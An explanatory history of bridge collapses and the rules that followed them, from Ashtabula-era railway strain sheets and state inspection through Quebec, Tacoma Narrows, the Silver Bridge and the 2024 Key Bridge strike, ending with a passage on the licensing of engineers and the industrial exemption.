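Railways generally let the builder choose the form of the bridge but required drawings, tests of the iron and a *strain sheet* listing the calculated force in each part. The railway's own engineer, or a consultant, could then check the builder's figures before anyone cut the iron. Aldrich writes that each bridge now had at least two independent checks. In 1884 Cooper, later the consulting engineer for the Quebec Bridge that collapsed in 1907, published a general specification, which other engineers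 widely debated. By 1888 his specifications banned cast iron from every part of a bridge. Gasparini and Fields write that the Ashtabula bridge collapse had drawn attention to how unreliable iron castings were.

These specifications did not cover older bridges or bind other railways. In 1873, after a road bridge at Dixon, Illinois, fell and killed about 60 people, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) appointed a committee on preventing bridge accidents, which could propose rules for everyone. Seven members signed four separate reports in 1875. James Eads and Charles Shaler Smith drafted a law that set minimum loads and maximum stresses and required each state to appoint a bridge expert whom the society had examined. Two other members, Thomas Clarke and Julius Adams, expected the inspectors to be political appointees and feared that an incompetent inspector's approval would protect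 the owners of bad bridges in court. They preferred to make the society's standard the legal one, so that after an accident a bridge weaker than the standard would count as evidence of neglect.

The committee could not agree, and the ASCE dissolved it in November 1876, a month before Ashtabula. Even after that disaster, a proposal to draft a model law failed in a members' postal vote, and bills failed in the Ohio legislature and in Congress. The accident had more effect through the courts, where claims cost the railway over $600,000. Other companies hurried to inspect their bridges.

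### New York and Massachusetts check the calculations

Several states had inspected railway bridges since the 1850s, but most of their officials had little expertise and no power to order repairs. Some states employed a single commissioner at $500 a year. Ohio's inspector had nearly 1,700 bridges and trestles to examine, and he seems to have found nothing wrong at Ashtabula. In Maine, the commissioners reported year after year that one bridge needed replacing. When someone protested in 1878 that it was rotten, they ran a locomotive over it and declared it "safe for the present".

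Such tests proved very little. A bridge that holds one locomotive may break under a slightly heavier one, and the test can stretch the iron and weaken the bridge. Vose knew of a road bridge that passed a test and later collapsed under less than half the test load. He thought five minutes of arithmetic would have shown that it was unsafe on the day it opened.

New York was the first state to require strain calculations for railway bridges. In October 1883 a bridge on the Rensselaer & Saratoga collapsed and killed three people, and the state's railroad commissioners found that nobody at the company was clearly responsible for inspecting bridges. In January 1884 they asked for drawings and strain sheets for every railway bridge in the state. They hired Stowell, a trained bridge engineer, to check the calculations and tell the companies what to change.

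The demand covered old bridges as well as new ones, although such rules usually exempt existing installations. Many companies strengthened their bridges before sending in the plans because they feared bad publicity. The commissioners' final report ran to 1,600 pages and listed many unsafe bridges that companies had improved only after Stowell criticised them.

Massachusetts followed after the Bussey Bridge in Boston collapsed under a commuter train on 14 March 1887, killing 23 people and injuring more than 100. According to the Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners' *Special Report*, the bridge fell because two iron hangers that held up a floor beam failed. Both were already cracked, one through seven-eighths of its thickness. The builder had bent them off centre, which weakened them, and had enclosed them so that an inspector could see only a small part of one loop. The commissioners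 thought an ordinary locomotive strained them near or beyond the point of permanent stretching. Aldrich cites a later analysis that put the stress at 48,000 pounds per square inch, roughly enough to break them.

The railway bought the bridge in 1876 from Edmund Hewins, who signed his proposal as agent of the Metropolitan Bridge Company, which did not exist. The railway did not ask about the company, and nobody qualified checked the design. The man who inspected the bridge every spring and fall had trained as a machinist. He did not know how the hangers were made and never thought they mattered until he saw them lying on the ground. Other railways had been using printed specifications for three years when Hewins rebuilt the bridge, but nothing required this one to use them.

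The commissioners admitted that their inspections could only be cursory, since Massachusetts had over a thousand bridges. They proposed that each railway have a competent civil engineer examine its bridges at least every two years and report to the state, with drawings and strain sheets if the state asked for them. A state expert would review the reports. The legislature agreed, and the commissioners hired George Swain of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Railways in the state spent an average of about $1.1 million a year on bridge repairs and replacements in the early 1880s and $1.8 million in 1888. Some of this increase may have come from alarm at the accident. Massachusetts did not publish reports on individual bridges, so its railways had less to fear from publicity than New York's.

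### Has a bridge "failed" if a train knocks it down?

Most American iron bridges had bars joined by large pins. Workers could assemble one quickly. One writer claimed that a 160-foot span took eight and a half hours, compared with ten to twelve days for a riveted bridge built by the British method. But a pinned truss usually depended on every bar, so the whole bridge could collapse if a derailed car broke one post. A riveted truss was more likely to stand, because its joints were rigid and the remaining bars could take over the load. In April 1887 a Baltimore & Ohio locomotive hit a cow on a pinned bridge and threw the cow against the truss, and the bridge collapsed.

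Stowell's work in New York convinced him that pinned trusses were a mistake. In failure records for 1873–85, collisions and derailments were the leading cause of collapse among pinned iron bridges, but no riveted lattice bridge had collapsed from either cause. He did not know how many bridges of each type were in use, which weakens the comparison, because a rare type will have few accidents however it is built. He had better evidence in photographs of riveted bridges that had lost posts in accidents and remained standing.

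Cooper rejected the criticism in an 1889 paper for the ASCE. He asked whether anyone wanted bridges that could withstand being hit by a train, and whether such accidents were failures of bridges or "failures of management". Stowell, the only person to dispute Cooper's view in the discussion, replied that trains did run into bridges, so a safe bridge had to survive a collision. He predicted that engineers would one day consider such a collapse "discreditable to its builder". J. A. L. Waddell, another prominent engineer, called a return to riveted trusses "retrograde" and blamed railway managers for buying bridges with bad floors.

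Cooper was partly right, since better track and brakes would have prevented some of these accidents, and no designer can allow for every possible collision. But derailments were common on American railways, so designers could foresee that some would happen on bridges, and engineers normally design for the loads they expect, even if someone else should have prevented them.

The journal *Engineering News* argued that the floor mattered more than the joints. Many bridges had wide gaps between the ties, the timbers under the rails, so derailed wheels dropped into the gaps and tore up the floor. On the Bussey Bridge the gaps were 15 to 18 inches, although the state had told railways in 1881 to keep them to 8 inches. One system combined heavy guard timbers with a ramp that led derailed wheels back onto the track, and it cost only $120 to $160 a bridge. Stowell agreed that guards were useful but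 noted that they would not have prevented many of the collisions on his list.

The accident near Woodstock, Vermont, on 5 February 1887 was hard to classify. An express apparently hit a broken rail and left the track about 450 feet before the bridge. Three cars fell 42 feet from the bridge to the ice, where fire from a stove killed 29 people and burned down the bridge. Stowell left Woodstock off his list of bridge failures because the truss had not given way, but *Engineering News* treated the accident as the obvious result of an unguarded floor. Stowell also left out small wooden bridges like the one near Chatsworth, Illinois, where 73 people died in August 1887 after a train ran onto a burning 15-foot span.

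A code written to prevent only the accidents that Cooper counted as bridge failures would have left most of these dangers alone.

| What went wrong | Example | What a code would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was too weak for ordinary trains | Ashtabula, as its investigators saw it | Standard loads, permitted stresses and checked calculations |
| Parts rotted or cracked | Tariffville, Bussey | Regular expert inspection, and parts that inspectors can see |
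| A train left the rails | Woodstock | Guard timbers, closely spaced ties and trusses that survive the loss of a bar |
| The bridge caught fire | Chatsworth | Fire protection, or a ban on wood |

The printed specifications dealt mainly with the first row. Aldrich argues that the narrow definition suited the new engineering profession because it put the blame on untrained outsiders like Stone rather than on the designs trained engineers preferred. Even among the critics, no one concluded from the fires that railways should stop building in wood.

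### What made bridges safer

The *Railroad Gazette* counted an average of 24 bridge accidents a year in 1873–77, 38 in 1888–92 and 25 in 1896–1900. The risk of an accident fell faster than the number of accidents, because the railways were running many more trains over many more bridges by the end of the century. The *Gazette* missed some accidents, but its counts are good enough to show the trend.

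Aldrich gives most credit to the replacement of wood by metal and later concrete. His failure rates imply that replacing 1,000 wooden bridges with iron ones would have prevented about one failure a year. That may overstate the benefit of iron, since the railways that could afford it may also have maintained their bridges better. In the dispute over pinned bridges, Stowell was right that they were less safe than riveted ones, but a poor railway in the 1870s was usually choosing between a pinned iron bridge and a wooden one. Cheap pinned bridges therefore probably saved lives by replacing wooden ones sooner.

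Engineers adopted riveted construction for short spans in the 1890s, and by 1904 one of them conceded that the British had been largely right. But riveting also became cheaper at about that time, because compressed-air rivet guns reduced the need for skilled workers and the price of steel fell. Better floors and regular inspection also helped prevent accidents, and improved brakes and steam heating reduced deaths when accidents happened. Aldrich does not try to measure how much of the decline came from specifications or state inspection, and their effects cannot be distinguished from those of the new materials in the accident counts.

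He concludes that most bridge disasters followed from deliberate choices to accept less safety in order to save money. Ashtabula was a blunder, but he rejects the view, common among engineers at the time, that bridges fell mainly because of mistakes. Better knowledge would not necessarily have changed the choices made to save money. In the early twentieth century, the Missouri Pacific's bridge engineer calculated that guard rails for its 10,000 or so bridges would cost $1.35 million, or about $135 each. At 6% interest, that came to roughly $80,000 a year, more than the railway would have saved even if the rails had prevented every wreck.

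## Quebec, Tacoma Narrows and later bridge failures: how investigations changed the rules

By 1900 American railways usually had an independent engineer check a bridge builder's calculations. The Quebec Bridge over the St. Lawrence, planned as the longest span in the world, received little independent checking. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had written some of the best-known bridge specifications, and few people felt able to overrule him.

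### Quebec, 1907

The design was a cantilever, in which two arms reach out from the piers and hold up a shorter span between them. The weight of the arms compresses the bottom chords, most of all near the piers. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, the bridge company's chief engineer had never worked on a bridge longer than about 300 feet, so the company relied on Cooper. In May 1900 Cooper lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which let the builders put the piers in shallower water and finish them sooner.

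If a bridge's depth and weight per foot stay the same, the force in its chords grows with the square of the span, so lengthening the span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet raises that force by 27%. The thicker steel needed to carry the extra force then adds more weight. The Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the steelwork, kept using weights it had estimated for the shorter span. In 1906, with much of the steel already made, an inspector reported that the bridge would weigh about 73 million pounds instead of 62 million. Cooper calculated that this raised the stresses by 7 to 10% and judged the bridge still safe, although his specification already allowed higher stresses than most engineers accepted. The Canadian government's bridge engineer had criticised those stresses in 1903, and the railways department proposed a second review of the design. Cooper objected that this would make him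 a subordinate, and the government gave in.

By August 1907 several bottom chords near the south pier were visibly bent. Cooper's inspector measured one bend that had grown from three-quarters of an inch to about 2 inches in a week. The builder's engineers insisted the chord had been bent before they installed it. On 29 August Cooper, who was in New York, telegraphed the builder's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. Nobody passed the order on to Quebec, and the bridge fell that afternoon. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, writes in American Scientist (2004) that only 11 of the 86 workers present survived, and that Cooper had never visited the construction site.

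Each chord consisted of four tall, thin steel ribs joined by light diagonal bars called latticing. Like the loose beams in Ashtabula's top chord, the ribs buckled easily on their own, so the chord was strong only while the latticing held them together. A royal commission concluded in 1908 that the latticing was too weak. It added that the error in the weight would have condemned the bridge even if the chords had been sound, and that engineers did not yet know enough about large steel columns to design them economically.

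The collapse did not immediately produce a new code. The Canadian government took over the rebuilding, appointed a board of engineers instead of relying on one consultant, and made the chords much heavier. Thirteen more workers died in 1916 when the new centre span fell during lifting, and the bridge opened the following year. An ASCE committee spent years testing steel columns, and Canadian engineers later adopted a ring and an oath. Petroski notes that designers stopped using cantilevers for the longest spans and went back to suspension bridges.

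### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

Suspension bridges had a history of failing in wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier collapses and added deep stiffening trusses and diagonal stay cables to hold the deck still. These worked so well that later designers forgot what they were for. The forensic engineer Sean Brady, summarising a 1977 study, writes that by the 1900s failure through wind-driven motion seemed so remote that designers probably did not consider it. Designers gradually left out the trusses and stays, which saved money and made bridges look more elegant.

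Leon Moisseiff's bridge at Tacoma Narrows in Washington State took this furthest. Its 2,800-foot main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. The two decks were about equally shallow for their length, but the deck in New York weighed 31,000 pounds per foot and the one at Tacoma less than 6,000. The older bridge's weight had kept it steady, so it was a poor precedent for a light one. Moisseiff treated wind as a constant sideways pressure, and by that calculation his bridge could withstand winds more than twice as fast as the one that destroyed it.

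Plenty of warnings preceded the collapse. Other new suspension bridges had moved in the wind, from small undulations at the Golden Gate to potentially destructive swings at the Thousand Islands Bridge. Tacoma's deck had risen and fallen in waves since the bridge opened in July 1940. On 7 November, in a wind of 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist instead, with one half of the main span tilting left as the other tilted right. It broke up about an hour later.

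Textbooks often attribute the Tacoma Narrows collapse to *resonance* with eddies in the wind, but the eddies came roughly four times too fast, as Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan objected in a physics journal in 1991. Resonance occurs when an outside force has a rhythm of its own that matches a structure's natural rhythm, like well-timed pushes on a swing. The force is usually said to come from eddies that form alternately at the top and bottom of a blunt object in wind. For a deck of this shape, the number of eddy cycles per second is about 0.11 times the wind speed divided by the deck's depth. The wind blew at 61.6 feet per second and the deck was 8 feet deep, so the eddies formed at 0.11 × 61.6 / 8, or about 0.85 cycles per second. The deck was twisting at about 0.2 cycles per second.

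A steady wind can drive this kind of twisting without any rhythm of its own. When the deck tilts, it changes the flow of air around it, and the changed flow exerts a twisting force on the deck. If that force acts in the direction in which the deck is already turning, it adds energy to every swing. A simplified equation shows the effect:

Iθ″ + (c − a)θ′ + kθ = 0

Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ is the speed of twisting and θ″ is its acceleration. I measures how hard the deck is to turn, k is its stiffness, c is the friction that damps the motion, and a is the push from the wind, which grows with wind speed. Below a critical wind speed, c is larger than a, and the twisting dies away. Above that speed, a is larger, and each swing is bigger than the last. Suppose friction takes 3% off each swing and the wind adds 5%. The twisting then grows by 2% a swing, and at 12 swings a minute it doubles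 about every three minutes. Engineers call this *flutter*, and they still debate the details of the airflow at Tacoma. Resonance with eddies may well explain the gentler up-and-down waves of the earlier months.

Three engineers who investigated the collapse for the federal government found that Moisseiff had followed accepted practice at the time. An inspector checking his drawings against the existing rules would have had no reason to reject them. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington had been testing a model of the bridge before it fell, and five days before the collapse he proposed cutting holes in the deck's solid side girders or covering them with curved plates. After the collapse, the university built a larger wind tunnel to test a model of the replacement at one-fiftieth of full size. Gravity supplies much of a suspension bridge's stiffness, so the model moves like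 the real bridge only if the wind speed is reduced by the square root of the scale. A wind of about 6 miles an hour (42 / √50) in the tunnel therefore represented a 42-mile-an-hour wind on the bridge. The new bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep and slots in the roadway to let air through.

This kind of testing became normal for long suspension bridges, at first because engineers made a habit of it and buyers required it. Owners also stiffened some existing bridges, including the Bronx-Whitestone in New York.

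### The Silver Bridge, 1967

The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia. It hung from chains of long steel bars, joined by pins through an eye at each end. On 15 December 1967 it collapsed in heavy traffic and killed 46 people.

The builders had used a new heat-treated steel that broke at about 105,000 pounds per square inch, and the design allowed it to carry 50,000, roughly twice what ordinary eyebars carried. The factor of safety against breaking was about 2.1. Because the steel was stronger, the design used fewer bars, with only two side by side in each link, compared with four in a similar bridge at Florianópolis in Brazil. If one of two bars breaks, the other cannot hold the joint straight, and the joint comes apart. The towers stood on rockers and needed the chains to stay upright, so all three spans fell together.

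The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, traced the collapse to a crack about an eighth of an inch deep in the eye of one bar. Corrosion and forty years of repeated loading had enlarged a tiny flaw. The depth at which a crack suddenly runs through steel varies inversely with the square of the stress, so doubling the stress cuts that depth to a quarter. This steel was also fairly brittle. The designers had based their factor of safety on the breaking strength of a sound bar, which did not show how small a crack could break a flawed one.

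The crack lay hidden inside the joint, and the NTSB found that no method then known could have detected it without taking the joint apart. Even so, the main reform was regular inspection. Congress ordered national inspection standards in 1968. From 1971, states had to keep an inventory of bridges on federally aided highways and have qualified inspectors examine them at least every two years. Congress extended the requirement to other public road bridges in 1978. The collapse had shown officials how little they knew about the country's bridges, and the rules did more to fix that wider problem than to catch hidden cracks in eyebars.

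Later collapses exposed gaps in bridge inspection. In 1983 a span of the Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut fell and killed three people. Ten years earlier workers had paved over the drains, and dirty water had corroded the pins and hangers that held the span up. The NTSB blamed poor state inspection and maintenance. In 1988 federal rules added closer inspection of parts whose failure could bring down a whole bridge. In 2007 the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell during rush hour and killed 13. According to UNC Charlotte's account, some of the plates joining its beams were half an inch thick when they should have been an inch. The plates had been too thin for forty years, but inspectors looked for deterioration and were not required to redo the original calculations.

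### The Key Bridge, 2024

At about 1:29 on the morning of 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main spans collapsed and six road workers died. Harbour pilots had raised the alarm, and police stopped traffic about 48 seconds before the impact, but nobody warned the workers.

*Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the NTSB's final report, found that a badly fitted label had kept a wire from seating properly in the ship's switchboard. The wire came loose and started the blackout. The NTSB also listed the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause of the collapse. For this bridge, that settles the question Cooper and Stowell argued about in 1889. In the NTSB's view, a bridge over a shipping channel has to allow for ships that go off course.

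The bridge opened in 1977. The national design standard then did not mention ship collisions, but the builders put fenders around the main piers. They also placed four *dolphins*, free-standing concrete-filled barriers, nearby. In 1980 a ship about a tenth of the *Dali*'s weight lost its steering and hit the same pier. The fender stopped it, and the owner rebuilt the fender to the original design. The *Dali* missed the dolphins.

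A different bridge supplied the stronger warning. In May 1980 a freighter brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, killing 35 people. The NTSB asked for standards on protecting piers, and eleven years later the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published guidance with a way to calculate the risk. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) sets out the formula:

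AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

AF is the expected number of collapses a year. N is the number of ships passing each year, and PA is the chance that a ship goes off course. PG is the chance that a stray ship hits a particular pier, and PC is the chance that the bridge then collapses. PF reduces the result to account for barriers or land that would stop the ship before it reached the pier. Engineers calculate AF for each pier and type of ship and add up the results. For an essential bridge, the total should be no more than 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years.

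After the accident, the NTSB used recent traffic to calculate the Key Bridge's annual risk of collapse. The result was 0.0029, almost 30 times the limit, or one collapse in about 340 years. Two piers accounted for 98% of that risk. Ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge in 2023, so the average risk per passage was less than one in a million. If the annual risk had been 0.0029 throughout the bridge's 47 years, the chance of a collapse at some point would have been about 13%. The true figure was lower because ships were smaller in the early years.

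Maryland had never done this calculation. Federal rules required it for new bridges on the national highway system. AASHTO recommended it for old ones, but nobody could compel their owners to do it. The Federal Highway Administration could require owners to assess only how much traffic weight an existing bridge could carry. Inspectors rated the bridge satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, and its pier protection as working properly, but they were checking the fenders' condition, not whether they could stop a modern ship. Maryland officials almost certainly knew about the guidance, because the state's highway administration sat on the committee that revised it in 2009.

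In March 2025 the NTSB named 68 other bridges, built before or around the time of the 1991 guidance, that had no assessment based on recent traffic, and asked their 30 owners to do the calculation. By late November, owners had reported 14 bridges over the limit and 22 under it, and were still working on 32, according to the NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The NTSB did not check the owners' calculations, but by those calculations more than a third of the bridges with results were above a limit that had existed for 34 years. Owners responded without a new law, much as New York's railways had strengthened their bridges when the state first asked for their calculations.

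A bridge can also pass the test with very little margin. In 2026 a consultant put the risk that a ship collision would collapse Michigan's Mackinac Bridge at 0.000097, according to WXYZ's *Mackinac Bridge falls below threshold of collapse risk from vessel collision*. The review described this as comfortably within the limit. But risk rises in proportion to the number of ships, so just over 3% more traffic would put the bridge over the limit, unless the consultant had already allowed for growth. In September 2026 a Coast Guard inquiry reported that a ship striking a bridge was the most feared accident at 8 of the 11 ports it studied (CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges*).

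### Do major bridge failures recur every thirty years?

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They picked out a series of bridge disasters involving accepted designs that engineers had used successfully before, and noticed that the disasters came about thirty years apart.

| Failure | Years since the one before | Effect that earlier designs could neglect |
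|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge, England, 1847 | – | Long iron beams twisting sideways under load |
| Tay Bridge, Scotland, 1879 | 32 | Wind pressure on tall spans |
| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | 28 | Buckling of very large compression members |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 33 | Twisting driven by wind |
| Milford Haven (Wales) and West Gate (Australia), 1970 | 30 | Small dents and welding stresses in thin steel plates |

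Their explanation starts with an effect too small to matter in the first bridges of a type, so designers can safely leave it out of their calculations. Over time, engineers forget why the method worked and where it stops working. Encouraged by each success, they build longer or lighter bridges until the neglected effect becomes large enough to destroy one. Sibly and Walker suggested that it might take thirty years for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the reasoning of the last. Petroski popularized the argument and drew a broader lesson from it, that engineers grow careless after long success and become cautious again after failures.

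Robert Stephenson, one of the most eminent engineers of the day, designed the Dee Bridge with cast-iron beams joined end to end and strengthened with wrought-iron ties. The span was nearly 100 feet, the longest of its type, and its factor of safety was only 1.5. The ties pulled off-centre and squeezed the top of the beams, which could then twist and buckle. A government inspector who disliked such bridges had passed this one because so many others seemed to work. In May 1847 workers laid five inches of stone on the deck, partly to protect the timber from sparks, and the next train fell through, killing five people. A royal commission then investigated the use of iron in railway bridges.

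The Milford Haven and West Gate bridges collapsed during construction within months of each other in 1970, killing 4 and 35 people respectively. Both were box-girder bridges, built as hollow steel boxes from thin welded plates. Welding leaves stresses locked into the steel, and no plate is perfectly flat. These defects are harmless in thick plates but can make thin ones buckle at lower loads. A British committee under Alexander Merrison wrote new rules limiting how far plates could deviate from flat and called for independent checks of both the design and the construction method. Owners then had to reassess box girders already in use and often strengthen them.

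The Tay Bridge is a weaker example, because its collapse looks at least as much like the result of poor work as of a good method pushed too far. A storm blew its highest spans into the river with a train carrying 75 passengers, and the court of inquiry blamed bracing too weak for the wind. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it. Petroski himself notes that none of its spans was longer than others of the time, and wind was not a new danger. The president of the court also called the bridge badly built and badly maintained, and a later study of photographs pointed to metal fatigue.

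The regular timing is less impressive because Sibly and Walker chose the five cases after the fact. If 20 bridge disasters prominent enough to qualify had happened at random between 1840 and 1975, each would have on average 20 × 6 / 135, or 0.89, successors 28 to 33 years later. About two disasters would come early enough to start a chain of five, so the expected number of chains would be about 2 × 0.89⁴, or 1.2. Chance alone would then usually produce a thirty-year pattern. With only 10 eligible disasters, the expected number drops to about 0.04, so a pattern would be surprising. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many other disasters Sibly and Walker could have chosen. Candidates include the suspension bridge at Angers in France, which killed more than 200 soldiers in 1850, and the railway bridge at Münchenstein in Switzerland, which killed more than 70 people in 1891.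 Sibly and Walker themselves offered the interval as "a point for discussion" and not as a serious finding.

In the early 1990s Petroski used the interval to suggest that a dramatic failure was due around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running directly to the towers. These bridges were getting longer and lighter, and their cables had begun to vibrate unexpectedly. No such collapse occurred, but in 2004 Petroski argued that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. They swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000 that the authorities closed them. After the Minneapolis collapse, he told Discover in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". By about 2012, according to Brady, he had excluded Minneapolis because its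 undersized plates were an ordinary error and not a new kind of behaviour.

This failed as a forecast of a date and a type of bridge, but the footbridges do support the proposed mechanism. People push slightly to each side as they walk, completing one left-right cycle about every second, and designers had always ignored this force. The natural sideways sway of these long, light bridges had a similar frequency. Once the deck began to move, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made them push in time with it and increased the sway. Engineers had seen crowds make road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and at the Golden Gate in 1987, but regarded these cases as oddities.

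The mechanism does not require failures to come thirty years apart. How soon a neglected effect becomes dangerous depends on how fast designers extend a type of bridge, and at Baltimore the danger grew because ships got larger while the bridge stayed the same. Two cable-stayed bridges collapsed in 2018, one under construction at Chirajara in Colombia and the other in Genoa, where 43 people died, but that year does not match the forecast for 2000 or the next one, for about 2030. The 2030 forecast would be a fair test only if someone specified beforehand which bridges count, what counts as a failure and how many years early or late it may come.

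## Licensing engineers, and the attempt to license software engineers

Edmund Hewins needed no licence when he sold a Boston railway the Bussey Bridge in the name of a company that did not exist. No American state required engineers to have one until 1907. ASEE Prism's *Becoming an Engineer* (2019) describes a public that, before then, was at the mercy of incompetent and even fraudulent people who could legally call themselves engineers. Over the forty years after 1907, every state passed a licensing law, but these laws left out most engineers who work for manufacturers. A licensing examination for software engineers attracted only 81 candidates in its first five sittings.

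### What a licence involves

An American engineer who wants a licence usually needs a degree and must pass an eight-hour exam in the fundamentals of engineering, complete four years of increasingly responsible work, and then pass a second eight-hour exam in one branch of engineering (McGuirt, 2007, *The Professional Engineering Century*). The licence belongs to a person, whereas most proposals to license AI developers would license companies.

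The law reserves certain work for licence holders, including consulting and being in "responsible charge" of an engineering project. People without a licence can do calculations and drawings, but a licensed engineer has to direct their work and stamp the final drawings with a seal that shows the engineer's name and licence number. Only licensed engineers may seal plans and submit them to a public authority, according to the trade magazine EC&M.

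The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City shows how the seal works after a failure. In 1981 two of its suspended walkways fell into a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the nuts under the upper walkway's beams held up only that walkway. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones and hanging the lower walkway from the upper one's beams. This doubled the load on the nuts, because they had to carry both walkways. The structural engineers approved the change without recalculating the connection. Missouri revoked the licences of the engineer who had sealed the structural drawings and the colleague who had managed the project.

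When a New York railway bridge collapsed in 1883, the state found that nobody at the company was clearly responsible for inspecting it. An engineer's seal establishes in advance who is responsible, at least for the design. It also gives engineers a personal reason to check work they might otherwise approve without review, though that incentive was not enough in Kansas City.

### From Wyoming to every state

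In the usual account, the first law licensing engineers grew out of a problem with irrigation maps in Wyoming. Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, and anyone who wanted to use state water had to send his office a map of the streams, canals and land involved. Johnston found that lawyers, notaries and others were drawing the maps and signing them as engineers or surveyors, which left the state with confused and inaccurate records. He and some colleagues drafted a licensing bill, and the legislature passed it in 1907.

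The account is probably right, but it relies heavily on Johnston's own recollection. NCEES's *The History of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying* (2020), the official history of the state licensing boards' national body, takes it from a letter he wrote years later, which reported "a most astonishing change" in the maps within a few months of the law taking effect. Luna's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (2020) says instead that unqualified people were filing mining permits. But it quotes the same remark about maps and plans, and NCEES's version explains why the state wanted maps. In both versions, the problem was bad paperwork, not a deadly accident.

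Louisiana followed in 1908, and Illinois began licensing structural engineers in 1915. By October 1921, 19 states had licensing laws, and in 1947 Montana became the last to pass one. Disasters sped up the process in two large states.

The St. Francis Dam north of Los Angeles failed just before midnight on 12 March 1928. Luna puts the deaths at about 400 and McGuirt at more than 500. The dam belonged to the city's water department, whose self-taught chief engineer, William Mulholland, had inspected it that day and judged it safe. California created a licensing board for civil engineers the following year.

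A licensing law probably would not have stopped Mulholland. He was one of the best-known water engineers in the country, and a new licensing board would very likely have accepted his decades of experience. The problem, as with Theodore Cooper at Quebec, was that nobody independent reviewed an eminent engineer's judgment. California's other response, a dam safety programme, dealt with this more directly. It covered dams owned by cities, which the state had not previously supervised.

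On 18 March 1937 a natural gas explosion destroyed a school in New London, Texas, and killed about 300 people, most of them children. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it collecting beneath the building. Texas passed two laws within months. One required gas companies to add strong-smelling chemicals called thiols, and the other required engineers to register with the state. The thiol requirement probably did more to prevent similar explosions, since anyone in a building can smell a leak, whereas a licensed engineer may never see the pipes after they are installed.

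Luna counts 40 states that already licensed at least some engineers by the time of the explosion, so Texas was late. She thinks the two disasters made legislators act faster, since similar bills elsewhere could be discussed for more than four years. But most states passed their laws without a disaster of their own.

The early licences also varied in what they required, and for most of the twentieth century an engineer could qualify in one state but not in another. Some boards gave only oral examinations. Others set questions that people trained in logic could answer without knowing much engineering, or that mainly tested memory of equations. According to *Professional Regulation*, a history from the National Society of Professional Engineers, 30 states gave the first common examination in the fundamentals in 1965, and all the boards were using both national examinations by 1984.

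### Canada and the iron ring

Several Canadian provinces passed licensing laws in 1920, and all of them required licences by the 1950s. Their laws generally cover anyone whose engineering work could endanger the public, including many employees whom an American state would exempt.

Canadian engineers also have a ceremony, separate from the licence. In 1922 Herbert Haultain, a mining engineer at the University of Toronto, proposed that new engineers take an oath, and asked Rudyard Kipling to write it. The first ceremony took place in Montreal in 1925. Engineers who take the oath receive a plain ring for the little finger of their working hand, where it rubs against the page as they write or draw.

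The early rings were wrought iron and the Quebec Bridge was steel, so the popular story that the first rings came from the bridge's wreckage is false. The ring gives its wearer no right to practise, and an engineer can wear one without ever obtaining a licence.

### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers are not licensed and do not need to be. NSPE counts more than 500,000 licensed engineers, about 28% of the 1.8 million working in the country. McGuirt's figures for 2007 were nearly 450,000 out of 1.5 million, or 30%, so the profession has grown without licensing a larger share of its members. Both percentages may be too high if some licence holders have retired.

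The main reason is the *industrial exemption*, which lets companies employ unlicensed engineers to design their own products. According to Design World, it typically covers employees of private firms that sell their products beyond the state. The exemptions vary by state, and the national council's task force compiled a table of them in 2013. ASEE Prism reports that the early laws already exempted engineers at large corporations such as General Electric. Federal employees are generally exempt from state licensing too, although the Army Corps of Engineers requires licences for its senior engineering posts.

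Even Wyoming, the first state to license engineers, has wide exemptions. The Wyoming Legislature's *Practice of Professional Engineering and Professional Land Surveying* exempts regulated utilities and telecommunications companies, as well as their employees when doing ordinary work for them. It also exempts irrigation companies when they take certain elevation measurements, although irrigation maps had led Johnston to propose the licensing law.

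An American company can therefore design a car, a medical device, an industrial robot or a telephone network without a licensed engineer. Some products face other checks. Federal officials must certify a new aircraft design, for example, regardless of who drew it. A bridge or a public building normally needs a licensed engineer's seal because an outside consultant designs it and a public authority has to approve the plans.

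There is a reasonable case for treating products differently. Nobody can build copies of a large bridge and test them to destruction, so the public depends heavily on the designer's competence. A carmaker can crash prototypes, correct the design and test it again. If the car is dangerous, customers can sue the company without knowing which employee designed the brakes. A team of several hundred people may also have no one who understands the whole product well enough to seal it honestly.

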